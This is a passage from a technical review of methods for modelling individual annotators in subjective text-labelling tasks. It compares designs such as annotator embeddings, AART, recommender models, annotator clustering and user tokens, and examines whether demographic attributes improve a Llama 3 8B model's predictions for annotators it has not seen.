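$$\alpha_a = (W_s s) \cdot (W_a u_a) \qquad\qquad \alpha_n = (W_s s) \cdot (W_n n_a)$$

The model learns the matrices *W*<sub>s</sub>, *W*<sub>a</sub> and *W*<sub>n</sub>, and the dot product makes each weight a single number. The model then adds α<sub>a</sub>*u*<sub>a</sub> + α<sub>n</sub>*n*<sub>a</sub> to the vector of a marker at the start of the text, before BERT's layers process it. The classifier bases its prediction on the vector that BERT outputs for this marker. Since the weights depend on the text, the same annotator vector can have a large effect on the prediction for a borderline insult and almost none on the prediction for "thanks, that helped".

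For Ema, *K*<sub>a</sub> is empty, so the formula for the average divides zero by zero. Her annotator vector either doesn't exist or still holds the random numbers it started with, which would shift predictions arbitrarily. If a developer sets both vectors to zero, the model predicts from the text alone. When Deng and colleagues tried their vectors on new annotators, the predictions were essentially no better than those from the text alone.

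Once Ema has labelled a few comments, a developer can immediately calculate the average of her label vectors ℓ, because those vectors already exist, but her annotator vector would need more training.

### A vector that needs fewer labels

The design of Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, is simpler. Their model, AART, adds the annotator's vector *f*(*a*) to the text's vector *e*(*x*) after the encoder has finished, and one shared layer predicts the label from the sum. The training objective has three parts:

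$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \sum_j \lVert f(a_j) \rVert_2 + \alpha \sum_{j,j'} \mathcal{L}_C(j, j')$$

The first part is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the label the annotator chose. The second penalises long vectors, so the model can't easily attribute a large effect to someone based on a few labels. λ and α weight the two added penalties.

The last part compares annotators who labelled the same text. If *j* and *j′* gave it the same label, their penalty is

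$$\mathcal{L}_C(j,j') = -\log \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(a_j) - f(a_{j'}) \rVert^2 / \tau)}{\sum_{k \in N_j \cup \{j'\}} \exp(-\lVert f(a_j) - f(a_k) \rVert^2 / \tau)}$$

where *N*<sub>j</sub> contains the annotators who disagreed with *j* and τ is a constant. The penalty is small when *j*'s vector lies closer to that of *j′* than to the vectors of people who disagreed. This pulls together annotators who tend to agree.

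AART's simplicity may limit what it can represent. Mokhberian and colleagues describe the final layer of their baseline as a linear transformation. If AART's final layer is linear too, its label scores are

$$W(e(x) + f(a)) = W e(x) + W f(a)$$

and the annotator's contribution, *W f*(*a*), is the same for every text. With two labels, this amounts to one shared ranking of texts from least to most offensive, plus a personal threshold for each annotator. It can represent Dev being stricter than Ben. It can't represent the pattern that Sap and colleagues found, where conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearwords. A separate head can, because it has its own weight for every feature of the text.

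Mokhberian and colleagues compared AART to a model with a separate head for each annotator and to a model trained on majority labels. They calculated macro-F1 in two ways. The first averages the scores for individual annotators, so that each annotator counts equally. The second pools all the labels, so that annotators who labelled more items count more.

| Data | Annotators (labels each) | Measure | Majority-label model | Separate heads | AART |
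|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 819 (60) | per annotator | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | | all labels | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony | 74 (192) | per annotator | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | | all labels | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets | 334 (35) | per annotator | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| | | all labels | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

Models with a separate head for each annotator beat the majority-label model on every dataset when all labels count equally, but lose to it on every dataset when all annotators count equally. They work well only for annotators with many labels. AART avoids most of this problem, but it beats the majority-label model by only one to three points when annotators count equally, and all the annotators in these tests were already in the training data.

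To see what the vectors contain, Mokhberian and colleagues also added invented annotators to the data, half of whom always voted with the majority and half against it. The two groups ended up with clearly separate vectors. The real annotators' vectors also varied with how often each person sided with the majority.

Ema has no vector in AART either. AART penalises long vectors, which favours those close to zero, so zero is a sensible substitute. The prediction is then again based on the text alone.

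### Borrowing from recommender systems

A film recommender predicts what a viewer will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to annotators. One part of the model encodes the text, another passes the annotator ID through a small network that produces 50 numbers, and a third combines the two and predicts the label. If two people label texts similarly, the model can give them similar numbers, and what it learns from one person's labels then affects its predictions for the other.

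They tested several designs on judgements of arguments. Five people had rated how concrete German comments about traffic planning were. A different five had judged whether the conclusions of English arguments were valid and whether they were novel. The scores are macro-F1, calculated for each annotator and averaged over ten training runs:

| Model | Concreteness | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
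| Trained on majority labels | 53.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Complete model per annotator | 54.6 | 44.0 | 41.8 |
| Separate heads | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Recommender, text encoder per annotator | 57.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Recommender, shared text encoder | 57.8 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

The shared recommender led by more than 18 points on validity and novelty, but Heinisch and colleagues also report that it predicted almost the same label for everyone. Little of its lead can therefore come from telling annotators apart, so the lead isn't strong evidence for relating annotators to each other.

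The difference in training data is a more likely explanation. For validity, the majority-label model learned from at most 746 labels, one per argument, while the recommender learned from all 2,152 individual labels. The recommender also trained for longer. The experiment lacks a content-only model trained on the same individual labels, which would show how much the annotator IDs contributed.

The recommender with a text encoder for each annotator produced different predictions for different people. One of the German comments reads "bike lane blocked by cars". Two annotators rated it highly concrete, two gave it the middle rating and one rated it vague. In one training run, the shared recommender predicted the middle rating for all five annotators, while the version with separate encoders predicted four of the five ratings correctly. But this version needs a complete language model for every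 annotator, which is impractical with hundreds of annotators.

People who build recommender systems call Ema's situation the cold-start problem. The model has learned no numbers for her ID, so it can't work out whom she resembles. Heinisch and colleagues say that their results don't apply to annotators missing from the training data, and suggest asking new users to label a few examples. They find it encouraging that the recommender predicted even the annotator with the fewest labels well on validity and novelty. On validity, it scored 64.7 for this person, who had given 85 training labels, compared with 45.5 for separate heads. But the model gave nearly everyone the same answer, so this may only mean that the person often agreed with the others.

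### Grouping annotators who agree

Davani and colleagues suggested clustering annotators when there are too many for separate heads. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, worked this out in four steps:

1. For each pair of annotators, take the items that both labelled and measure their agreement, usually with kappa.
2. Treat 1 minus the agreement as a distance, and use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the annotators into groups, usually three.
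3. Within each group, take the majority label for each item.
4. Train a model or a head for each group on these labels.

Grouping annotators gives the heads more labels to learn from. Eleven people labelled the sentiment of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, and one gave 46% of the labels while another gave 4%. The method sorted them into groups of three, three and five. The groups are still uneven, with 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 labels, but even the smallest number is nearly twice the 676 labels from the annotator who gave 4%.

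Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, but most had too few annotators to need grouping. They grouped annotators in 15 datasets, and in 11 of those, one head per group scored higher than one head per annotator. The largest improvement, from 25.1 to 62.5 in macro-F1, was for Nigerian Pidgin, but it reflects the weakness of the baseline more than the benefit of grouping. About 55% of the tweets in that dataset are negative, and a model that always answers "negative" would score about 24, so the per-annotator heads had learned almost nothing.

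A more basic problem is that all these scores measure how well the groups' combined vote matches the majority label. Belay and colleagues didn't test whether a group's head predicts the labels of the people in it, so their method may predict the majority better without predicting any individual better.

The method can't place Ema in a group until she has labelled some items that known annotators also labelled. A developer could then calculate her agreement with each of them and assign her to the group she agrees with most, without retraining. With three groups, this means choosing one of three predictions, which should take far fewer labels than learning a new head. Ema would then get the group's prediction, however much she differs from its other members.

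### Writing the annotator into the text

The easiest method to set up is to write the annotator's ID into the model's input, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with "unique identifier 72". The model needs no new parts, but it has to learn during training that these digits go with a certain way of labelling.

Small models have trouble using an annotator's ID when it is written into the text, because they read the digits as ordinary pieces of text. Deng and colleagues found that attaching the ID usually lowered accuracy. A common variant keeps the simplicity of this method but adds a new word to the model's vocabulary for each annotator, with its own trainable vector. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) call this a user token in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*.

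An untrained user token has the same problem as any other untrained vector. The failure is harder to notice when the ID is written in digits. If a developer enters "unique identifier 263" for Ema, the model still returns a rating. Any effect the number has on that rating comes from its accidental resemblance to the codes of known annotators, and nothing in the output shows that the code is meaningless.

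### The best design depends on the data

Sarumi and colleagues compared several designs on seven datasets, all with two possible labels and the same annotators in training and test. They also tried describing each annotator with a composite vector, which joins the average vector of the training texts that the person labelled positive (as hateful, for example) to the average vector of those they labelled negative. Unlike Deng and colleagues' label average, it reflects which texts received which label.

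These are the macro-F1 scores on individual labels. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Data | Annotators | Alpha | Text only | User token | User token and composite | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab hate speech | 18 | 0.25 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 |
| Emotions | 82 | 0.27 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| Brexit hate speech | 6 | 0.35 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 71.7 |
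| Offensive tweets | 819 | 0.36 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Sexism in Arabic tweets | 3 | 0.52 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| Verdicts on behaviour | 2,500 | 0.58 | 53.3 | 58.5 | 60.4 | 53.5 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 8 | 0.65 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 82.3 |

Adding the user token improves results by 0.4 to 9 points over the same encoder given only the text. This is better evidence that IDs help with known annotators than the comparisons with majority-label models, because the text-only model is much closer to a proper content-only baseline. The gain is largest for tweets about Brexit, where three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants to Britain and the other three had a Western background.

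Sarumi and colleagues conclude that the user token is best when annotators agree little and that adding the composite vector helps when they agree more. The scores fit this rule, but the two designs differ by less than half a point on six of the seven datasets. The composite vector clearly helps only on the dataset of Reddit users' verdicts about who was at fault in a dispute, which also has the fewest labels per person. The vector may help there because it gives the model a better starting point than random numbers.

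Separate heads for each annotator never performed best, and on three datasets they did worse than a model that used only the text. The comparison is a little unfair to this design because Sarumi and colleagues built the heads on a different encoder from the other designs, but the result agrees with what Mokhberian and colleagues found for annotators who had labelled few items.

Sarumi and colleagues also ran about 3,000 trials on smaller samples of the data. Performance was more strongly related to the number of labels per annotator than to the number of annotators or the size of the dataset. On most datasets, performance levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per annotator.

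The best design also depends on the goal. For the Brexit tweets, the model with the user token predicted individuals' judgements 9 points better than the text-only model, but when Sarumi and colleagues combined the predictions into a majority vote, the text-only model was slightly ahead (72.7 against 72.2). A developer who only needs the majority's opinion may gain nothing from modelling individuals.

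### What can carry over to a new annotator

All the ID-based designs fail for Ema because her code is arbitrary. If *c* is the code of a new annotator, the best possible prediction from the text and the code is the same as the best prediction from the text alone:

$$P(y \mid x, c) = P(y \mid x)$$

A better architecture can't change this. Training with IDs might still improve predictions for new annotators a little by helping the model learn what people have in common, as the pooled heads of Tavernor and colleagues did. But the model can't use an ID to predict how Ema differs from everyone else.

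To predict the judgements of a new annotator, Ema, a model needs information about her that also applies to annotators in the training data. Attributes provide this, because a college degree, for example, can mean the same for Ema as for the known annotators who have one.

Ema's own labels also meet this condition. Given a set *S* of comments and her ratings of them, a model can estimate *P*(*y* | *x*, *S*). The label average, the composite vector and her agreement with known annotators all summarise *S*. A developer can also use *S* to train a vector or a head for her while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

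For the Reddit verdicts, Sarumi and colleagues described each annotator by the average vector of other texts the person had written. This scored 57.1 for known annotators, compared with 53.3 for using only the text being judged and 58.5 for the user token. In principle, the method also works for new annotators, but few datasets include anything their annotators wrote.

A developer can use a sign-up form to collect a new user's age, gender, race and education before the user has labelled or written anything. Attributes are therefore the only one of these sources that could improve a model's first prediction for someone like Ema.

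## Do personal attributes help a model predict annotators it has never seen?

A model can use Ema's age, gender, race and education only if it has learned from other people how these attributes relate to ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a language model learns this from labelled data. Adding attributes somewhat improved their model's predictions for known annotators but made almost no difference for new annotators like Ema.

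### The experiment

The experiment used five datasets that record each annotator's ID, age, gender, race and education. Four contain the offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment ratings already described. In the fifth, 261 people rated 1,993 tweets from "not intimate at all" to "very intimate". Together the datasets hold 21,632 texts and 147,648 labels from 2,614 annotators. (The preprint by Orlikowski and colleagues gives 147,297 labels because it counts about 350 fewer safety ratings.) Earlier researchers had reported significant effects of attributes on all five tasks, so if anything, the choice of data makes it more likely that attributes will help prediction.

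The personal attributes are cruder in some datasets than in others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, left two of the five datasets out of their own study partly for this reason. The safety data record generations, such as millennials, instead of narrower age bands, and everyone in the sentiment data is at least 50.

For each task, Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with a layer that gives a score to each possible rating. Developers build reward models in the same way, to learn from human ratings how good a chatbot's answers are. The four versions of the model differ only in what they read before the text:

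| Version | Description of the annotator |
|---|---|
| Text only | none |
| Attributes | hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree |
| ID | unique identifier 72 |
| ID and attributes | the ID, followed by the attributes |

The text-only version is the content-only baseline. The main experiment took 1,200 training runs, covering every combination of four versions, five tasks, two splits and 30 random starting points.

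### Known annotators

On the instance split, where the texts are new but the annotators are not, attributes raised macro-F1 on all five tasks, but annotator IDs raised it much more. A model given both did about as well as one given only the ID. Orlikowski and colleagues report these scores only in a chart, which runs from 0.20 to 0.50, and describe even the best as moderate.

Deng and colleagues had found that writing an ID into the text usually lowered accuracy, but their models were much smaller. Llama 3 also encodes each number of up to three digits as a single unit with its own vector, and Orlikowski and colleagues trained these vectors along with the rest of the model. A code like 72 could therefore work much like a user token.

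Part of the gain from IDs probably comes from the model learning how often each person uses each rating. On offensiveness, the text-only model predicted only the most common rating well, and its macro-F1 was slightly lower than that of a chat model not trained on the task. With an ID, the model can also predict a rarer rating for the people who often give it, which raises macro-F1.

The training set for the safety result seems to include the 19 people removed from DICES-350 for poor work, since it has 30,012 labels for 244 conversations, or exactly 123 per conversation. This also complicates the result, because a model given annotator IDs can very easily predict anyone who gave every conversation the same label.

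Attributes had no consistent effect on models that had not been trained on the task. When Orlikowski and colleagues described the annotator to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, macro-F1 rose by about 3 points on politeness but mostly stayed the same or fell slightly on the other tasks. A 70-billion-parameter version improved slightly on three tasks and got worse on safety and offensiveness. Training therefore changed how the model used attributes.

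### IDs help most where people disagree

Orlikowski and colleagues also checked whether the ratings predicted for a text's annotators were distributed like their real ratings. They measured the difference between the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of ratings that would have to move for the two to match, multiplied by how far they would have to move.

For the comment about voting, the real ratings are three 1s, a 4 and a 5. If a model predicts 1 for everyone, a fifth of the ratings must move three steps and another fifth must move four, so the distance is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4. If it predicts 1 for Ana, Ben and Carla and 4 for Dev and Ema, only Ema's rating must move one step, so the distance is 0.2.

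They split the texts of each task into a half with more disagreement and a half with less. On the half with more disagreement, annotators' attributes brought the predictions closer to the real ratings, and annotator IDs brought them closer still. On every task except offensiveness, the model with IDs did almost as well on these texts as on the others. The versions of the model differed much less on texts where annotators mostly agreed.

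This is useful for anyone who wants to know how a fixed panel of annotators would divide over a new text. However, the text-only model is a weak baseline here. It predicts the same rating for everyone, so if each person's predicted rating counts once, it can never predict a split. A model trained on label distributions would be a stronger baseline, because it can predict a split without information about who the annotators are.

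### New annotators

On the annotator split, adding attributes, IDs or both barely changed macro-F1. IDs could not have helped, because the model has learned nothing about a new annotator's ID. The result for attributes surprised Orlikowski and colleagues, because the same attributes had helped a little on every task when the annotators were known.

The training data included nearly all the test texts, so the model could learn how people in general rate each one. The main thing left to predict was how each new annotator differs from that general rating. Personal attributes had a good chance to help with this, but they did not improve the predictions.

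The five test sets contain 530 new annotators, but 297 of them rated sentiment and only 25 rated safety. A different 25 people might have given a somewhat different result on safety. The confidence intervals don't reflect this variation, because they come from repeating the training, not from drawing new annotators. But the results agree across all five tasks, so together they are stronger evidence than any one of the smaller tasks alone.

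### A rare profile works as an ID

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using attributes to identify individual annotators. To check, they went back to the instance split and compared known annotators whose profile nobody else shared with those who had the most common profiles. The gains from attributes were largest for annotators with unique profiles, while those with common profiles showed no consistent or substantial gain.

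If Dev is the only Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree among the annotators, that description identifies him as precisely as "unique identifier 72" would. The model can learn from his training labels that the description goes with a lot of 4s. This improves its predictions for Dev on new comments, but the model has learned about Dev, and the pattern may not hold for the next person who fits the description.

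Counts of the most common profiles show how thinly the annotators are spread:

| Task | Annotators in the splits | People with the most common profile | Profiles treated as common | People with those profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 261 | 16 | 5 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | 262 | 17 | 5 | 48 |
| Politeness | 506 | 24 | 5 | 97 |
| Safety | 123 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 86 | 1 | 86 |

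For every dataset except the sentiment one, Orlikowski and colleagues chose the number of common profiles so that the two groups would be about the same size. As a result, roughly a fifth of the annotators in the first three datasets have a unique profile.

Adding more attributes makes the problem worse. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, counted profiles in the offensiveness data with occupation as a fifth attribute and found 177 among the 262 annotators. If *u* of these profiles belong to one person each, the other 177 − *u* belong to at least two people each, so

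$$u + 2(177 - u) \le 262$$

and *u* is at least 92. More than a third of the annotators therefore have a unique profile once the data include their occupation. A richer description of each person looks as if it should help a model generalise, but in a small dataset it also makes each person easier to memorise.

Orlikowski and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. In that case, attributes really would be more informative about them. They also point out that nobody can test whether a unique profile helps predict new people, because the one annotator who has it is in either the training data or the test data. They still think memorisation is more likely, since IDs help so much. One way to check would be to shuffle the profiles among the annotators before training. If false profiles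 helped with known annotators as much as true ones, the model could only be using them as IDs.

The comparison with common profiles is also less decisive than it looks. In the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment data, all the common profiles belong to white people. The text-only model learns mostly from people like them, so its predictions may already match their judgements. In that case, adding attributes would help little even if the model used them properly.

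Memorising unique profiles can't easily explain the whole gain on sentiment either. Fewer than 86 of the 1,481 annotators there (under 6%) have a unique profile, yet attributes improved the overall score. Profiles that two or three people share might account for some of the gain, because they narrow down who is labelling. The model may also have learned some real effects of attributes, but if so, they were too weak to improve its predictions for the 297 new annotators in the sentiment test.

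### One hundred people and 200 profiles

An invented example shows why memorised profiles help so little with new people. Suppose a dataset records five age groups, two genders, five races and four levels of education, which makes 5 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 200 possible profiles. Suppose also that there are 100 annotators and, for simplicity, that every profile is equally likely.

The chance that none of the other 99 annotators shares a given annotator's profile is (199/200)⁹⁹, or about 61%. So about 61 of the 100 annotators have a unique profile, and the model can use their attributes as an ID.

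Of 100 new annotators, on average about 61 have a profile that nobody in the training data shares. Another 30 match exactly one annotator in the training data, and only 9 match two or more. The training data therefore usually contains at most one person with the same profile as a new annotator.

Real annotators are spread less evenly across profiles than in this example, so more of them share one, but the data are similar in scale. After dropping the rarest categories, Occhipinti and colleagues still had 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 possible profiles for 251 offensiveness annotators. They gave their models at most two attributes at a time, because narrower profiles left too few annotators to estimate how a group rates.

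One match can even be worse than none. Suppose the average rating of annotator *a* is

$$\mu + \delta_z + u_a$$

where μ is the average over everybody, δ<sub>z</sub> is the effect of the person's profile and *u*<sub>a</sub> is whatever else makes this person strict or lenient. Let τ² be the variance of the profile effects and σ² the variance of the personal differences. If only Dev has his profile, the data reveal δ<sub>z</sub> + *u*<sub>a</sub> but give no way to separate the two.

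If a model applies Dev's average to a new person with the same profile, it gets the profile effect right but wrongly carries over Dev's personal strictness, and the expected squared error is 2σ². If it ignores the profile and predicts μ, the expected squared error is τ² + σ². Copying Dev is better only if profiles explain more of the variation between people than everything else about them combined (τ² > σ²).

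If *n* known people share the profile, the model can average their judgements, and the error falls to σ²(1 + 1/*n*). This is better than ignoring the profile when *n* is greater than σ²/τ². If profiles accounted for 5% of the variance between annotators, σ²/τ² would be 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the model would need at least 20 people with the same profile. In the offensiveness data, the most common profile has 17 people.

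Adding attributes didn't make the trained models noticeably worse at predicting new annotators, so the models can't have copied known people this crudely. One reason may be that Orlikowski and colleagues chose the learning rate for the annotator split by testing on a separate set of new annotators, which favours settings that make the model rely less on memorised profiles.

### Count people, not labels

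A model could learn the effect of each attribute instead of treating each profile separately. For example, it could learn the effect of education from everyone with a degree, whatever their age, gender and race. This requires far fewer people than learning every combination. But the sample size for learning how an attribute affects ratings is still the number of annotators, not the number of labels. A dataset with tens of thousands of labels may therefore have too few annotators to reveal a small effect.

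Take another invented example, with 104 annotators in two groups of 52, perhaps those with and without a degree. Everyone rates the same conversations. People differ in their average strictness with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each individual rating also varies around the person's usual level with a standard deviation of 1. If everyone gives *m* ratings, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

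$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{52}\left(0.5^2 + \frac{1^2}{m}\right)}$$

More ratings per person shrink the second term in the brackets but leave the first unchanged. Even with unlimited ratings, the standard error can't fall below 0.5 × √(2/52), or about 0.098.

| Annotators per group | Ratings per annotator | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 10 | 1,040 | 0.116 |
| 52 | 50 | 5,200 | 0.102 |
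| 52 | 350 | 36,400 | 0.099 |
| 52 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.098 |
| 208 | 10 | 4,160 | 0.058 |

Collecting 350 ratings per person instead of 10 takes 35 times as much work and barely improves the estimate. Collecting 10 ratings each from four times as many people gives a much better estimate than collecting 350 each from the original group, and it takes about a ninth as many ratings.

This is because Dev's 350 ratings all come from the same strict person. They give a very precise estimate of his strictness, but no evidence about whether other people with his education are strict too. If the group with degrees happens to include a few more people like Dev, collecting more ratings from the same people won't reveal that this was chance. If the true difference between the groups were 0.1, an estimate with a standard error of 0.098 would have the wrong sign about 15% of the time.

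Treating the 36,400 ratings as independent would give a standard error of about 0.012, eight times too small. Ordinary training has much the same problem because it counts every label as a separate example. The model can then fit a chance difference between two groups of 52 people as if it had been observed in thousands of people.

The estimates are less precise for small groups. The offensiveness training set has 183 annotators. If 10 of them belonged to a minority and the spread between people were again 0.5, the standard error of the difference between that minority and everyone else would be at least 0.16.

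Too few annotators may well explain the result on safety, where the training set has only 86 people, but this is a poor explanation for sentiment, where the training set has 1,036. An attribute that divides those people fairly evenly, such as gender, would give two groups of about 518 and lower the minimum standard error to about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.1. Attributes still made no notable difference on sentiment, so their effects on those ratings are probably small. Orlikowski and colleagues suspect that attributes have small effects on subjective text ratings in general. Wang and colleagues likewise found that no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same item in D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN.

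Macro-F1 may also hide small effects. Suppose a model correctly learns that people with Ema's attributes rate comments 0.1 higher on average. It will make a 5 slightly more probable for her, but its prediction, the most probable rating, will usually stay the same. The lack of a gain therefore shows only that whatever the model learned about attributes seldom improved its guesses about individuals. Attributes may still affect ratings.

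### Limits of the experiment

All the annotators were in the United States, so this experiment can't show whether an attribute would matter more in data from several countries, or whether the country itself would be informative.

It also covers only age, gender, race and education, because these are the attributes that all five datasets record. It leaves out politics and religion, for example, and the attitudes that Sap and colleagues found closely related to ratings of racist posts. Those posts were chosen to be about race, whereas most of the texts here have no particular connection to the attributes of the people who rated them. Orlikowski and colleagues expect the effect of an attribute to depend on the content, so race might help predict reactions to racist comments even if it adds little for ordinary emails.

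The result for new annotators comes from one model. Orlikowski and colleagues found the same pattern with Mistral 7B, a similar model from another developer, but they tested it only on the instance split and only for intimacy and offensiveness, with ten training runs per version. Their results with Qwen2.5 were too unstable to use. A different architecture might make better use of attributes. Xu and colleagues report good results from a model that uses attributes to choose which of its sub-networks process a text, although at least 85% of the annotators in their offensiveness, politeness and safety tests also appeared in the training data.

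Llama 3 8B is also small and old by late-2026 standards. A stronger model might already encode more about how groups of people differ, and so need training data from fewer annotators. But it would still have to make the same prediction for everyone who shares Ema's profile.

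## Do other studies find the same for new annotators?

Other studies mostly find, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, that conditioning a model on the annotator barely improves its predictions for new annotators. Several studies report large gains from annotator attributes, but usually most of their test annotators also appear in the training data. The best evidence that attributes help predict new annotators' judgements comes from two datasets with more than 10,000 annotators each, and the improvement is tiny on the one with the cleaner test.

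### An early warning

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets whose annotators wrote the texts themselves. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. In CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote 11,096 questions. In MNLI, 380 people wrote about 400,000 sentences, each of which followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

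When Geva and colleagues added the writer's ID to the input, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, even though these questions have correct answers and it shouldn't matter who wrote them. A gain of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA could be chance. BERT could also recognise the most productive writers of CommonsenseQA from their questions alone. If a writer has habits that correlate with the correct answer, a model can learn those habits instead of the task.

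To test this, they held out groups of five people who had each written few examples, trained on everyone else's examples, and compared accuracy on the held-out examples with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. Results on the other datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher on MNLI.

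To test whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues held out each dataset's five most productive writers one at a time, then replaced some of the other people's training examples with 10% to 30% of that person's. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, this raised accuracy on the person's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points. Those questions hadn't become any easier, so the model must have lacked information about how the person writes. On MNLI, the change made little difference.

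Ema's case is different because she rates comments that other people wrote, so her habits don't show in the text. But Geva and colleagues proposed keeping the test annotators out of the training data, and that remedy applies to her as well, although many later studies didn't adopt it.

### A 17-point gain turns into a loss

Deng and colleagues ran both kinds of split on five datasets. For the annotator split, they trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the other 30%. These are the percentages of individual labels that BERT predicted correctly, with and without the two vectors that describe each annotator:

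| Data | Known annotators, text only | Known, both vectors | New annotators, text only | New, both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 37.9 |
| Emotions | 63.0 | 69.9 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Inference | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Offensive tweets | 75.1 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

The sentiment result is the most dramatic, and a simple baseline helps to explain it. Repeating each known annotator's most frequent rating, without reading the text, is right 49.5% of the time. BERT is right only 47.1% of the time when it reads the text but doesn't know who is rating. People's rating habits are therefore very informative in this dataset, and the vectors let the model learn them. The model hasn't learned any habits for new annotators, and their meaningless vectors make its predictions worse. Its accuracy for them is 37.9%, close to the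 37.5% that giving everyone the most common rating scored in the test on known annotators.

Deng and colleagues accurately describe the loss on new annotators as minimal to none on the other four datasets, where the model with both vectors is less than a point below the text-only model. But the vectors were supposed to improve predictions, and they don't, whether the model uses both or only one. Across the five datasets and three versions of the model, 14 of the 15 results for new annotators are below the text-only score, and the other is above it by 0.02 points. Deng and colleagues add that new annotators were not the main focus of their work.

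Xu and Jurgens nevertheless say in their survey that models of this type generalise across annotators. That could be true if the vectors represent attributes, since new annotators share attributes with known ones. But Deng and colleagues' results contradict it for vectors learned from annotator IDs.

### Attributes that help and IDs that hurt

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They used a large dataset of online comments. Five people rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and each person rated about 20 comments. The annotators also reported their age, race, gender, education, politics, LGBT status, parental status and how important religion was to them. A short survey asked what kinds of websites they used, whether they had seen or received toxic comments, and whether they considered such comments a problem.

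Fleisig and colleagues turned these answers into sentences, such as "The reader is a 55-64 year old white female", and put them in front of the comment. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual rating.

| Input | Error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and ID | 0.92 |
| Text and attributes | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
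| Text, attributes and ID | 0.85 |
| Text, attributes and survey answers | 0.69 |

The last version reduces the error by 22%. The main goal was to predict how members of the group that a comment attacks would rate it, and for these people the last version reduces the error from 0.89 to 0.73.

However, Fleisig and colleagues didn't test new annotators separately. They split the data by comment and put about nine in ten comments in the training set. If they chose those comments at random, almost everyone in the test data had also rated training comments.

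A full set of answers also identifies most people. The dataset came without IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of attributes and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. The best version of the model received these attributes and answers, so some of its advantage may come from memorising individuals.

If so, it seems strange that the IDs themselves made the predictions worse. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model uses words better than arbitrary codes, and they cite a comparison with Jury Learning, a model that has a separate trainable vector for each annotator. Gordon and colleagues had earlier tested it on the same data. With attributes but no IDs, the error was 0.81 for Jury Learning and 0.77 for Fleisig and colleagues' model. Adding IDs greatly helped Jury Learning, which could use them, and cut its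 error to 0.61, but it raised the error of Fleisig and colleagues' model to 0.80.

One result is harder to attribute to memorisation. A model that received only the annotator's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as with the full set of attributes. On average, 31 annotators fit each combination of answers, with a standard deviation of 142. The groups are so uneven that a typical annotator belongs to a large one. The expected size of a randomly chosen annotator's group is

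$$\frac{31^2 + 142^2}{31} \approx 680$$

A model can't identify an individual annotator from a description that fits hundreds of people, so this gain should carry over at least partly to new annotators. However, one of the three answers is an opinion about toxic posts rather than an attribute like age or education.

The other results are erratic, which weakens the evidence. Race alone gave an error of 0.88, no better than the text alone, and the opinion alone gave 0.87. Gender, LGBT status and social media use each gave 1.0, which is worse than the text alone and close to the error from giving every comment the average rating. Some of these training runs may have failed. If so, differences of 0.1 between versions are not very reliable.

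### Routing by attributes

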